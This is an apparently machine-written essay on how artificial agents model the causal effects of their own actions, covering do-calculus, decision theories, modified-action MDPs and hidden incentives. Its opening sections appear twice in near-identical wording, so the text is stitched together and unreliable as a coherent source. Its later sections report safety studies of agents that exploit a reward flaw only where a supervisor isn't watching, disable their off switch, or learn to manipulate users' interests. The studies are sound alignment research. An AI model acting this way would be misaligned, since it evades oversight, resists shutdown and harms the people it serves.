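# Where an artificial agent gets its causal model of its own actions

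## What it means to model the effects of one's own actions

An artificial agent that chooses by expected outcome lists its possible actions, predicts what would follow from each, and takes the one with the best predicted results. Prediction requires a causal model, which is a representation of what the agent's actions bring about. If this model is wrong, the agent can choose badly even when its goal is good. A programmer may have written the model explicitly, or it may be encoded in the weights of a neural network. Robots, game-playing programs, recommender systems and language models that operate a computer all need such a model.

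Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, gives the expected utility of an action x as

EU(x) = Σ_y P_x(y) · U(y)

Here y ranges over the possible outcomes, U(y) is the value of outcome y, and P_x(y) is the probability that y would happen if the agent did x. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, notes that decision theorists have written a lot about U and rather little about P_x.

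P_x(y) often differs from the ordinary conditional probability P(y | x), which is easy to estimate as the share of cases with x that also had y. Sick people see doctors, so an agent that relied on P(ill | visit) would avoid the doctor in order to be healthy. In another of Pearl's examples, it would tamper with barometers to reduce the chance of storms. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) describes a firm that advertises heavily every December and credits the campaign with sales that the holidays might have brought anyway. The holiday season is a confounder, a common cause of an action and an outcome that makes them vary together even when the action does not cause the outcome.

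### Causal graphs and interventions

Researchers use a causal graph to record what the conditional probabilities leave out. The graph is a diagram of variables and arrows, in which an arrow means that changing the first variable can change the second. The arrows cannot form a loop, so when two things influence each other, as income and spending do, the modeller gives each period its own variables and has income this month affect spending next month. One variable, called the action variable, stands for what the agent does.

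Sprinklers have been the stock example for decades. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Galles and Pearl, 2013) uses a graph in which the season affects the rain and the sprinkler, either of these can wet the pavement, and wetness makes the pavement slippery. *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (2025) uses a version in which a weather sensor turns the sprinkler on when the sun shines. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can conclude that the day is sunny, but switching it on by hand doesn't make the sun come out.

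An agent that sees a sprinkler on should condition on that observation, written P(Y | A), which means updating its beliefs, including those about what caused the sprinkler to be on. If the agent switches the sprinkler on itself, it should model an intervention, written P(Y | do(A)), which sets the variable from outside and cuts the arrows into it in the causal graph.

The cutting has an exact form. Each variable in the graph comes with a probability distribution given its parents, the variables with arrows pointing straight at it, and the product of all these factors is the joint distribution:

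P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π_i P(x_i | parents of x_i)

Intervening on a variable means removing its own factor, substituting the chosen value wherever the variable appears in the other factors, and leaving those factors otherwise unchanged. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that the do-operator has a meaning only once someone has specified a causal graph. A table of frequencies, however large, is not enough to determine which factor to remove.

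### The caretaker's log

A lawn is in a dry or a rainy month with equal chance. A caretaker who knows the month runs the sprinkler only in dry months. The grass then gets wet with these probabilities:

| Month | Sprinkler | Chance of wet grass | Occurs in the caretaker's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | On | 0.7 | Yes |
| Dry | Off | 0.1 | No |
| Rainy | Off | 0.9 | Yes |
| Rainy | On | 1.0 | No |

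Now an agent takes over from the caretaker. Its goal is wet grass, and water is free. It cannot see what month it is, but it has the caretaker's log. The caretaker ran the sprinkler only in dry months, so P(wet | on) = 0.7, and left it off only in rainy months, so P(wet | off) = 0.9. The agent concludes that keeping the sprinkler off makes wet grass more likely, so it leaves it off.

Intervention gives the opposite advice. Turning the sprinkler on does not change the month, which stays dry or rainy with probability one half:

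P(wet | do(on)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.85

P(wet | do(off)) = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5

So the agent gets wet grass half the time when it could get it 85 percent of the time. The month is the confounder, and the log is observational data, meaning that someone chose the actions for reasons that also affect the outcome. If the caretaker had chosen by coin toss every month, the log would hold interventional data, and its plain averages would have been near 0.85 and 0.5.

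The correct calculation uses a probability of wet grass of 1.0 for a rainy month with the sprinkler on and 0.1 for a dry month with it off, but the log contains neither case. From only the log and the fact that months are evenly split between rainy and dry, P(wet | do(on)) could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.85 and P(wet | do(off)) anywhere from 0.45 to 0.95, so the agent can't tell which action makes wet grass more likely. Most people would fill the gaps because they know that sprinklers wet grass, but they did not learn that from this log. Galles and Pearl exclude such gaps by definition, since they consider what records can establish only where every combination of the observed variables has positive probability.

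An expert's sensible decisions can produce a log that misleads anyone who sees less than the expert did. Suppose wet grass scores 1 and running the sprinkler subtracts 0.2. In a dry month, the average score is 0.5 with the sprinkler on and 0.1 with it off; in a rainy month, it is 0.8 with the sprinkler on and 0.9 with it off. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, for every history of observations. The caretaker's policy of running the sprinkler only in dry months is the best available, with an average score of 0.7. An agent that cannot tell whether the month is dry or rainy cannot follow that policy. It should always run the sprinkler, which averages 0.65, rather than never run it, which averages 0.5.

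### Two rules of choice

Philosophers have built a rule of choice on each kind of probability. Evidential decision theory picks the action a with the highest value of

Σ_o P(o | a) · U(o)

and causal decision theory picks the one with the highest value of

Σ_o P(o | do(a)) · U(o)

where o runs over outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces the distinction to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who in 1978 separated an act's value as news from its efficacy in attaining goals. If the agent has already observed something, both rules condition on that as well.

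Everitt, Leike and Hutter put the two rules on one small graph, in which a hidden state s affects both the action and the outcome, and the action affects the outcome:

P(o | a) = Σ_s P(o | s, a) · P(s | a)

P(o | do(a)) = Σ_s P(o | s, a) · P(s)

Conditioning and intervening differ only in the belief about the hidden state s, which is the month in the lawn example. Conditioning on the sprinkler being on in the log raises the probability of a dry month to 1, while intervening to turn it on leaves that probability at one half.

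The lawn example is not a fair refutation of the evidential rule. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes the data the rule needs as records of what similar agents observed, did and got when facing the same decision problem. The caretaker knew the month and the new agent does not, so the caretaker faced a different problem. Because the new agent chooses without knowing the month, its choice is no evidence about the month. If the agent had the two missing numbers and used its own probabilities instead of the caretaker's frequencies, the evidential rule would also give 0.85 and 0.5.

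Schulte and Poupart (2024) prove in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* that conditional and interventional probabilities are equal when one conditions on all the direct causes of an action. Their example is a hockey player who shoots only when healthy and close to the goal, and who scores only if, in addition, the goalkeeper is unfit, which has probability 1/2. For a player who knows they are healthy and close to the goal, the conditional and interventional probabilities of scoring are both 1/2. A coach who sees the player's position but not their health would also see half of the shots from close range go in. But if the coach ordered a shot from there, it would succeed only 1/4 of the time, because half of the players given that order would be injured.

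Defenders of the evidential rule have long answered awkward cases this way, by conditioning on more information. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, calls the result sophisticated evidential decision theory and argues that it emulates causal reasoning, since someone has to pick out which variables confound the correlation. I think this is right about the lawn, because we can't tell from the log's frequencies that the month is the variable to hold fixed.

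## What it means to model the effects of one's own actions

An artificial agent that chooses by expected outcome lists the actions open to it, predicts what would follow from each, and takes the one with the best predicted results. To make these predictions, it needs a causal model, which is a representation of what its actions bring about. A programmer may have written the model explicitly, or it may be encoded in the weights of a neural network. Robots, game-playing programs, recommender systems and language models that operate a computer all need such a model. An agent with a good goal can still choose badly if its model of its own effects is wrong.

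Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, gives the expected utility of an action x as

EU(x) = Σ_y P_x(y) · U(y)

Here y ranges over the possible outcomes, U(y) is the value of y, and P_x(y) is the probability that y would happen if the agent did x. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, observes that decision theorists have written a lot about U and rather little about P_x.

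The ordinary conditional probability P(y | x), the share of cases with x that also had y, is easy to estimate but often differs from P_x(y). Sick people see doctors, so an agent that relied on P(ill | visit) would avoid the doctor in order to be healthy. In another of Pearl's examples, it would tamper with barometers to reduce the chance of storms. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) describes a firm that advertises heavily every December and credits the campaign with sales that the holidays might have brought anyway. The holiday season here is a confounder, a common cause of an action and an outcome that makes them vary together even if the action does not cause the outcome.

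### Causal graphs and interventions

Researchers use a causal graph to represent what the conditional probabilities leave out. A causal graph is a diagram of variables and arrows, in which an arrow means that changing the first variable can change the second. The arrows cannot form a loop, so when two things influence each other, as income and spending do, the modeller gives each period its own variables. Income this month then affects spending next month. One variable, called the action variable, stands for what the agent does.

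The sprinkler is the standard example. Galles and Pearl (2013), in *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects*, draw a graph in which the season affects both the rain and the sprinkler, and both of these wet the pavement, which makes it slippery. In another version, from *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (2025), a weather sensor turns the sprinkler on when the sun shines. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can conclude that the day is sunny, but switching it on by hand does not make the sun come out.

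Seeing the sprinkler on calls for conditioning, which means updating beliefs given a variable's observed value, including beliefs about its causes. Switching it on calls for an intervention, which sets the variable from outside and cuts the arrows into it. Conditioning is written P(Y | A), and intervention is written P(Y | do(A)).

The cutting has an exact form. Each variable in the graph comes with a probability distribution given its parents, the variables with arrows pointing straight at it, and the product of all these factors is the joint distribution:

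P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π_i P(x_i | parents of x_i)

Intervening on a variable means removing its own factor from the joint distribution, substituting the chosen value wherever the variable appears in the other factors, and leaving the rest unchanged. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that the do-operator has a meaning only once a causal graph is specified. A table of frequencies, however large, does not determine which factor to remove.

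### The caretaker's log

A lawn is in a dry or a rainy month with equal chance. A caretaker who knows the month runs the sprinkler only in dry months. The grass gets wet with these probabilities:

| Month | Sprinkler | Chance of wet grass | Occurs in the caretaker's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | On | 0.7 | Yes |
| Dry | Off | 0.1 | No |
| Rainy | Off | 0.9 | Yes |
| Rainy | On | 1.0 | No |

Now an agent takes over. Its goal is wet grass, and water is free. It cannot see what month it is, but it has the caretaker's log. The "on" entries all come from dry months and the "off" entries all come from rainy months, so P(wet | on) = 0.7 and P(wet | off) = 0.9. The agent concludes that the grass is more likely to be wet if it leaves the sprinkler off, so it does.

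Intervention gives the opposite advice. Turning the sprinkler on does not change the month, which stays dry or rainy with probability one half:

P(wet | do(on)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.85

P(wet | do(off)) = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5

So the agent gets wet grass half the time when it could have had it 85 percent of the time. The month is the confounder, and the log is observational data, which means that someone chose the actions for reasons that may also affect the outcome. If the caretaker had tossed a coin every month to choose the action, the log would hold interventional data, and its plain averages would have been close to 0.85 and 0.5.

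The correct calculation, however, uses 1.0 for a rainy month with the sprinkler on and 0.1 for a dry month with it off, and the caretaker never tried either combination. If the agent has only the log and the fact that months are evenly split between rainy and dry, P(wet | do(on)) could lie anywhere from 0.35 to 0.85 and P(wet | do(off)) anywhere from 0.45 to 0.95, so the agent can't tell which is higher. Most people would readily fill the gaps because they know that sprinklers wet grass, but they did not learn that from this log. Galles and Pearl exclude such gaps by definition, since they ask what records can establish only where every combination of the observed variables has positive probability.

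An expert's sensible decisions can produce a log that misleads anyone who sees less than the expert did. Suppose wet grass is worth 1 and running the sprinkler subtracts 0.2. In a dry month, running it nets 0.5 and leaving it off nets 0.1. In a rainy month, running it nets 0.8 and leaving it off nets 0.9. The caretaker's rule of running it only in dry months is therefore the best available policy, and it averages 0.7. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, for every history of observations. An agent that cannot tell whether the month is dry or rainy cannot follow the caretaker's policy. It should always run the sprinkler, which averages 0.65, rather than never run it, which averages 0.5.

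### Two rules of choice

Philosophers have built a rule of choice on each kind of probability. Evidential decision theory picks the action a with the highest value of

Σ_o P(o | a) · U(o)

and causal decision theory picks the one with the highest value of

Σ_o P(o | do(a)) · U(o)

where o runs over outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* credits the distinction to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who in 1978 separated an act's value as news from its efficacy in attaining goals. If the agent has already observed something, both rules condition on that as well.

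Everitt, Leike and Hutter put the two rules on one small graph, in which a hidden state s affects both the action and the outcome, and the action affects the outcome:

P(o | a) = Σ_s P(o | s, a) · P(s | a)

P(o | do(a)) = Σ_s P(o | s, a) · P(s)

Conditioning and intervening differ only in the belief about the hidden state s, which is the month in the lawn example. Conditioning on the sprinkler being on in the log raises the probability of a dry month to 1, while intervening to turn it on leaves the probability at one half.

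The lawn example does not refute the evidential rule. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) describe the data the rule needs as records of what similar agents observed, did and got when facing the same decision problem. The caretaker faced a different problem, because he knew the month and the new agent does not. Since the agent chooses without knowing the month, its choice is no evidence about the month. If the agent had the two missing numbers and used its own probabilities instead of the caretaker's frequencies, the evidential rule would also give 0.85 and 0.5. The two rules still give different answers where somebody has predicted the agent's choice, as in Newcomb's problem.

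Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, prove that the conditional and interventional probabilities are equal when one conditions on all the direct causes of an action. In their example, a hockey player shoots only when healthy and close to the goal, and the shot then goes in only if the goalkeeper is unfit, which has probability 1/2. For a healthy player close to the goal who knows both facts, the conditional and interventional probabilities of scoring are both 1/2. A coach who sees the player's position but not the player's health also finds that half of the shots from close range go in. But ordering a shot from there would succeed only 1/4 of the time, because half of the players given that order would be injured.

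Defenders of the evidential rule have long answered awkward cases in a similar way, by conditioning on more information. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, calls the result sophisticated evidential decision theory and argues that it emulates causal reasoning, since it has to hold the confounders fixed. That seems right in the lawn example, where the frequencies in the log don't identify the month as the variable to hold fixed.

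The causal side has its own difficulty, because an agent's choice may not really be an intervention. Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening*, argue that much of the dispute depends on whether one conditions on an event or on an action to bring that event about. *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* objects that an intervention, in the technical sense, requires some influence on the action that is independent of its ordinary causes. No such influence acts on a robot whose program and inputs fix its behaviour, yet the robot still has decisions to make. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) raises the related worry that, in the formalism, nothing in the model causes an intervention, whereas in a real experiment the experimenter's model determines which intervention to perform.

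The essay's remedy goes back to the philosophers David Lewis and Brian Skyrms. List the hypotheses K about everything the agent cannot influence, work out the expected utility of the action under each, and average:

EU(a) = Σ_K P(K) Σ_o P(o | a, K) · U(o)

With "dry" and "rainy" as the hypotheses, this again gives 0.85 and 0.5, without cutting any arrows. It still relies on a causal assumption, which someone made by listing the month among the things the sprinkler cannot influence.

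### Which outcomes count as effects

An intervention changes only the variables that lie downstream of it, those that a path of arrows connects to the action variable. The arrows leaving the action variable therefore determine what an agent counts as the result of its choice. Three different graphs reproduce the caretaker's log exactly, even if the log has a column for the month:

| Arrows leaving the sprinkler variable | Chance of wet grass if set on | Chance of wet grass if set off | Choice |
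|---|---|---|---|
| To the grass | 0.85 | 0.5 | On |
| To the grass and to the month | 0.7 | 0.9 | Off |
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 | Indifferent |

Calculating the sprinkler's effects with an arrow to the grass alone also requires the two probabilities missing from the log. With an arrow to the month as well, the agent follows the causal rule and still leaves the sprinkler off, in order to bring on a rainy month. With no arrows from the sprinkler, only the month affects the grass. If the caretaker occasionally broke the watering rule, the data would soon refute this last graph, because the grass would differ between sprinkler on and sprinkler off within the same kind of month. However often the caretaker broke the rule, the data would not refute the arrow from sprinkler to month as long as the caretaker's choices still tracked the season. Ruling out that arrow takes outside knowledge, for instance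 that the month began before anyone touched the tap. Schulte and Poupart use this same principle, that causes do not come after their effects, to orient arrows in time-stamped data.

Researchers often model agents with a variant of the causal graph called a causal influence diagram. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) define it as a causal graph with decision nodes for the agent's choices, utility nodes for what the agent is trying to maximise, and structure nodes for everything else. Arrows into a decision node show what the agent can observe when it chooses. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) points out that, unlike the nodes in an ordinary causal graph, a decision node has no probabilities of its own. A policy supplies them. Any variable not downstream of the decision has the same distribution under every policy, so the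 agent cannot gain by trying to influence it.

A diagram in *Agent Incentives* describes a system that recommends posts to a user and earns utility from clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. Because the diagram has an arrow from posts to opinions, shifting the user's opinions is another way for the system to get clicks. If that arrow is deleted from the model the system uses to plan, the system has no reason to choose posts for their influence on opinions, though the posts it chooses will still influence them.

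### Where the model can come from

A designer can supply the whole model, or just the variables and the possible arrows between them. Engineers rarely write the whole model for a modern system. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), an AI agent's world-model "is learned during training, not crafted by human engineers". Training can use records of what other people or systems did and what followed, which carries the same risks as the caretaker's log. According to *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026), such records are enough without any causal machinery if the agent conditions on its own action and the full state, nothing unobserved affects both action and outcome, and the data cover the relevant actions and states. The lawn example meets none of these conditions.

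The agent can also run its own trials. One month with the sprinkler on in the rain would begin to provide data on a combination missing from years of the caretaker's log. MacDermott and colleagues describe the cleanest form, a randomised trial in which an outsider assigns actions to agents similar to this one and records the results.

Finally, an agent can learn from demonstrations, by watching an expert whose job it will take over. Galles and Pearl imagine someone who is about to replace the operator of a complex production plant. The newcomer watches the operator for a long time and knows which dials the operator consults, but cannot read all of them. The newcomer therefore cannot tell whether the plant responded to the operator's action or to the condition, shown on a hidden dial, that prompted the action. A learner that copies the operator also risks self-delusion, the error of treating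 its own chosen action as evidence about hidden facts. For example, it turns a valve as the expert would have done, then infers from having turned it that the unread dial must have been high.

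## What the designer fixes in advance

Records, trials and demonstrations can show an agent the effects of its actions only after someone has decided what counts as an action and what it could affect. Torresan and Baltieri (2024), in *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition*, argue that most accounts of causal learning start from a model whose variables and relationships a scientist has postulated, and so never explain how an agent acquires one. Designers of artificial agents make similar choices, sometimes without noticing, for instance when they decide which column of a log to label "action" or which training algorithm to run.

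### Action as a variable or as an index

In reinforcement learning an agent learns from rewards, and researchers usually describe its world as a Markov decision process. This consists of states, actions, a reward for each state and action, and a distribution P(s′ | s, a) over the next state s′ when the agent does a in state s. The process assigns no probability to the action, so a is an index that selects a distribution, even though the bar is the usual notation for conditioning. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) points out that control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers leave the agent out of the probabilistic model, so when they "condition" on an action they are picking one distribution from a family.

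This makes every action an intervention by definition. Conditioning on an action changes beliefs about its causes only if the model contains a probability of the action given those causes. Let θ be a hidden fact and o what the agent observes after doing a. Up to a constant, the two ways of updating are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

When the action is an index, there is no factor P(a | θ), so the agent can only update with do(a). Suppose the lawn agent has the full table of probabilities, turns the sprinkler on and finds the grass wet. Its probability of a dry month falls from 0.5 to 0.35/0.85, or about 0.41, because wet grass is a little more likely in a rainy month. If the agent instead used the caretaker's habits as P(a | θ), it would become certain that the month is dry, whether or not the grass was wet.

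The definition specifies what the numbers mean, but not where they come from. A programmer who fills in the page for "on" from the caretaker's log will write 0.7 where 0.85 belongs, and the error will not show in the notation. Some statisticians therefore use both an ordinary variable and an index. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) has a treatment variable T and a separate regime indicator with three values: give the treatment, withhold it, or leave the decision to whoever normally makes it. T is fixed in the first two regimes and varies in the third. *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (2013) treats the regime indicator as a parameter, so it selects a distribution but does not have one of its own. With both symbols, one can write down the assumption that grass under a running sprinkler behaves the same no matter who decided to run it, which is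 false for the caretaker's log.

An agent can't predict what it will do next if its model treats actions only as indices that select a distribution over observations. A joint model predicts both actions and observations, so it treats actions as variables again. This reopens the question of whether the agent should condition on an action or intervene on it.

Rats may treat their own actions as interventions. Torresan and Baltieri describe an experiment in which rats learned that a light was followed by both a noise and food. The experimenters then gave them a lever that made the noise. Rats that heard the noise after pressing the lever searched for food less eagerly than rats that heard it without pressing anything. This is consistent with rats not treating a noise they made themselves as evidence of the light. The experimenters cautioned that the result does not show rats can plan an intervention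 to get food.

### Which event is the action

A robot's program issues a command and its motors carry out a movement, but the two may differ if a supervisor intervenes or a gear breaks. The designer can define the action as the command, the movement, or the entire policy.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, worked out what follows from each choice. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds one function to an ordinary Markov decision process, P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. This function can represent the effects of supervisors, safety constraints, faulty motors and damage the agent does to itself. Because it depends on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who checks what the agent would do in some other situation before letting it proceed.

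They compared four algorithms. Three of them estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after executing a in s, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · (expected value of the next state)

These three algorithms differ only in how they value the next state s′. The fourth, an evolution strategy, tries out whole policies and keeps changes that raise total reward, without estimating Q.

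| Algorithm | Value given to the next state | What it comes to optimise |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′ | Reward in a world without overrides |
| Virtual Sarsa | Q(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from the agent's own policy | Reward in a world without overrides |
| Empirical Sarsa | Q(s′, a′), with a′ the action actually executed | Reward with later overrides, as if the present command were safe |
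| Evolution strategy | None | Actual reward, overrides included |

All three Q-based algorithms credit a reward to the action that was executed. When a supervisor replaces "exploit" with "abort", the bad result lowers the estimate for "abort" and leaves the estimate for "exploit" unchanged. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best without overrides, provided every action keeps being executed in every state. Overrides can break that condition. To converge, Empirical Sarsa also needs a stable solution to exist, and they construct a case without one.

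Their own test environment offers the agent a task in simulation or in reality. Completing the task pays 0 in simulation and 2 in reality; exploiting a flaw in the reward pays 1 and 3. Whenever the agent enters the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation, and if the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, which costs 3. One time in ten, the environment sends the agent to the task it did not choose. Each algorithm ended with the same policy in all 100 training runs. The average rewards below follow from the payoffs, without discounting:

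| Algorithm | Task chosen | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose the real task and completed it honestly everywhere would average 1.8. The evolution strategy scored higher by behaving well only where the supervisor was looking. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable here despite their low scores, because they attempt the exploit where the supervisor can see it, which reveals that the reward is faulty.

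Ignoring overrides is harmful when they result from damage to the agent. In one of two further environments, an agent could disable its off switch to avoid interruption. In the other, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves were random. No algorithm got both right, because each either accounted for overrides in both environments or ignored them in both. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa ignored them, so they left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy accounted for them, so they avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

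A designer can get the right behavior in both environments by choosing which move the log records. If the log for the whisky environment holds the commanded move instead of the executed one, stumbling becomes an ordinary effect of giving commands while drunk, and Q-learning will learn to avoid the bottle. For the off switch, the designer keeps the executed move in the log. The agent can't make this choice from experience, since in both cases a command fails to go through. Changing the log works only when the override depends on what the policy does in the current state, so it doesn't work when a supervisor first tests the agent in simulation.

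How events are matched to interventions also affects whether anyone can prove a causal model wrong. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, illustrate this with a dialogue. Sofia is sure that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave the distribution of A unchanged. Omar does something that fixes B at 5, but A is now fixed at 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. She counts his action as an intervention on B alone only if the distribution of A hasn't changed, so her prediction cannot fail, even if B causes A.

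Jørgensen and colleagues prove that any way of reading actions as interventions that satisfies four natural-looking requirements is circular like Sofia's, so every model that fits the observational data passes every experiment. They work out five readings that avoid the circle, each of which gives up something attractive. They suggest that scientists avoid it in practice by using protocols and background knowledge to restrict what counts as carrying out an intervention. The lawn agent's designer would have to declare, before any trial, that the command "on" sets the sprinkler and nothing else. If the command then also changed a variable that the sprinkler does not affect according to the graph, the result would count against the graph. Without the declaration, the designer could always keep the graph by saying that the command had set that variable too.

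### Constraints on the arrows

Designers can rule out many arrows in a causal graph before any data arrive, most simply by time order. For example, *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) presents a general graph for sequential decisions in which each variable depends only on the most recent time step. Any ten variables form 45 pairs, and a strict time order leaves only one possible direction for an arrow in each pair.

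Time order alone never establishes a causal arrow. A caretaker who waters before a forecast dry spell does not cause the dry weather. Records can also be too coarse to show which event came first. A monthly log puts the sprinkler and the wet grass in the same row, so someone has to learn their order from another source.

The designer can also assume that an action directly changes few things. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, start from the theorem that no learning algorithm can generalise beyond its data without preferring some solutions to others. They recommend, among other preferences, assuming that changes in the data come from interventions on few variables, that each variable depends on few others, and that causal chains are short. Assuming that a new button directly changes at most two of ten variables, for example, reduces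 the possible sets of changed variables from 1,024 to 56.

How many things an action changes depends on the variables used to describe the world. Turning a camera slightly changes almost every pixel in its image, but only one angle. Goyal and Bengio therefore require the change to be sparse in the appropriate semantic space, so someone, or some earlier stage of learning, must already have found good variables. Some actions, such as cutting the power to a building, do have many direct effects. An agent that allowed each action at most two direct effects would have to attribute the others to something else. A preference for few effects is safer, since enough data can overcome it. Goyal and Bengio describe such built-in preferences as "training data in disguise" and note that their flaws show most with large datasets. The assumption that actions change little is therefore most useful to an agent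 that can run only a few trials.

### Effects hidden by the training algorithm

An accidental error in an agent's causal model can lead it to choose badly, but designers sometimes want to leave a particular effect out of its planning. For example, a recommender system could raise its click rate by making its users' tastes more predictable, and its owners may not want it to aim for this. Many systems already do not aim for such effects because of how developers train them.

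Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied how easily that can change. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's input data caused by its own behaviour. They call an incentive to cause such a shift hidden if the algorithm behaves as though the incentive were absent, and revealed if the algorithm would learn to act on it given enough capacity and training.

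One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move, which it cannot see:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the agent's current reward by 0.5 and lowers its next one by 1, so the agent averages 0 per move if it always cooperates and −0.5 if it always defects. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, which makes the present reward the agent's only objective. The agent should then always defect. If it cooperates, it has found the effect of its actions on future reward, which the designer meant to hide.

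A simple learning algorithm almost always defected. The experimenters then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents in large populations then often cooperated, although the rewards and the discount factor had not changed. The learners that get copied are those doing well at the end of an interval, and their earlier moves tend to have set up a good reward.

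Learners cooperated even when selection happened after every move, which left no time to profit from an investment. Krueger and colleagues suspected the cause was a correlation between moves, since a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago. To test this, they ran Q-learning with a zero discount factor and no population. In three of five runs, the learner still cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time.

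The table shows how this can happen. If past cooperation and past defection were equally common whatever the agent did now, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But an agent that rarely changes its policy mostly repeats its previous move. Its average for defecting therefore moves towards −0.5, the payoff for defecting after a defection, and its average for cooperating moves towards 0, the payoff for cooperating after cooperation. This can make cooperating look as good as defecting. The agent's previous move is a confounder, like the month in the caretaker's log. If the agent could see that move, it would find defecting better by 0.5 in either row. So Q-learning can ignore a supervisor's overrides, as Langlois and Everitt proved for agents that observe the full state, and still learn an unintended effect when part of the state is hidden.

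In a second test, the learner predicted two random numbers instead of choosing moves. Both numbers had mean zero, so the best guess for each was zero. But a guess above 0.5 for one number removed all variation from the other at the next step. Such a guess immediately adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error, but it lowers the total over both steps if the other number's variance is larger than the error added. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent kept their guesses near zero, while those trained with population-based training often guessed less accurately on the present step to make the next one easier.

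Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever it shows them and stay away if they dislike what they see. Population-based training raised accuracy faster, and it also made users' interests and the mix of users shift faster. The extra shift appeared only in learners with accuracy above 60 percent. Since the researchers built the shift into the simulation, the experiment doesn't measure how strongly real recommenders change people. It does show that changing the training algorithm can increase the shift even when the performance measure stays the same.

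Their proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner inherits the conditions it has created. In both small tests, this made the learners behave much like the simple algorithms, except in some combinations of small populations and frequent selection, where up to 20 percent of moves were still cooperative. Context swapping did not work well in the recommender. Farquhar and colleagues suggest this is because the learners return to the same copies after a fixed number of steps, which weakens the incentive without removing it, and because the copies diverge in the meantime.

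### Effects removed from the planning model

Farquhar and colleagues prefer to remove the effect explicitly. They call part of the environment delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action, as a person's political beliefs may be. A recommender that plans without the arrow from posts to opinions still needs some values for the opinions. A path-specific objective supplies them from a default action. If Z is the delicate state, U the total reward and ā the default, then an ordinary agent scores action a by

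E[U(a, Z(a))]

and an agent with the path-specific objective scores it by

E[U(a, Z(ā))]

where Z(ā) is how the delicate state would have developed under the default. The agent gets credit for everything its action achieves except by way of Z. It has no reason to change Z and no reason to keep Z constant either, which distinguishes the method from penalties on side effects.

Suppose an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives a reward of 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and gets 10. An agent with the path-specific objective evaluates every plan as if the person will stay on the path, so it finds the short path useless and takes the long one.

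Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when the agent's actions violate this assumption. They made one action in ten random, so the agent sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident. The agent then took the short path, which was now free. It observes the person's actual position at each step and plans again from there, so its assumption is wrong only about how its next actions can affect that position.

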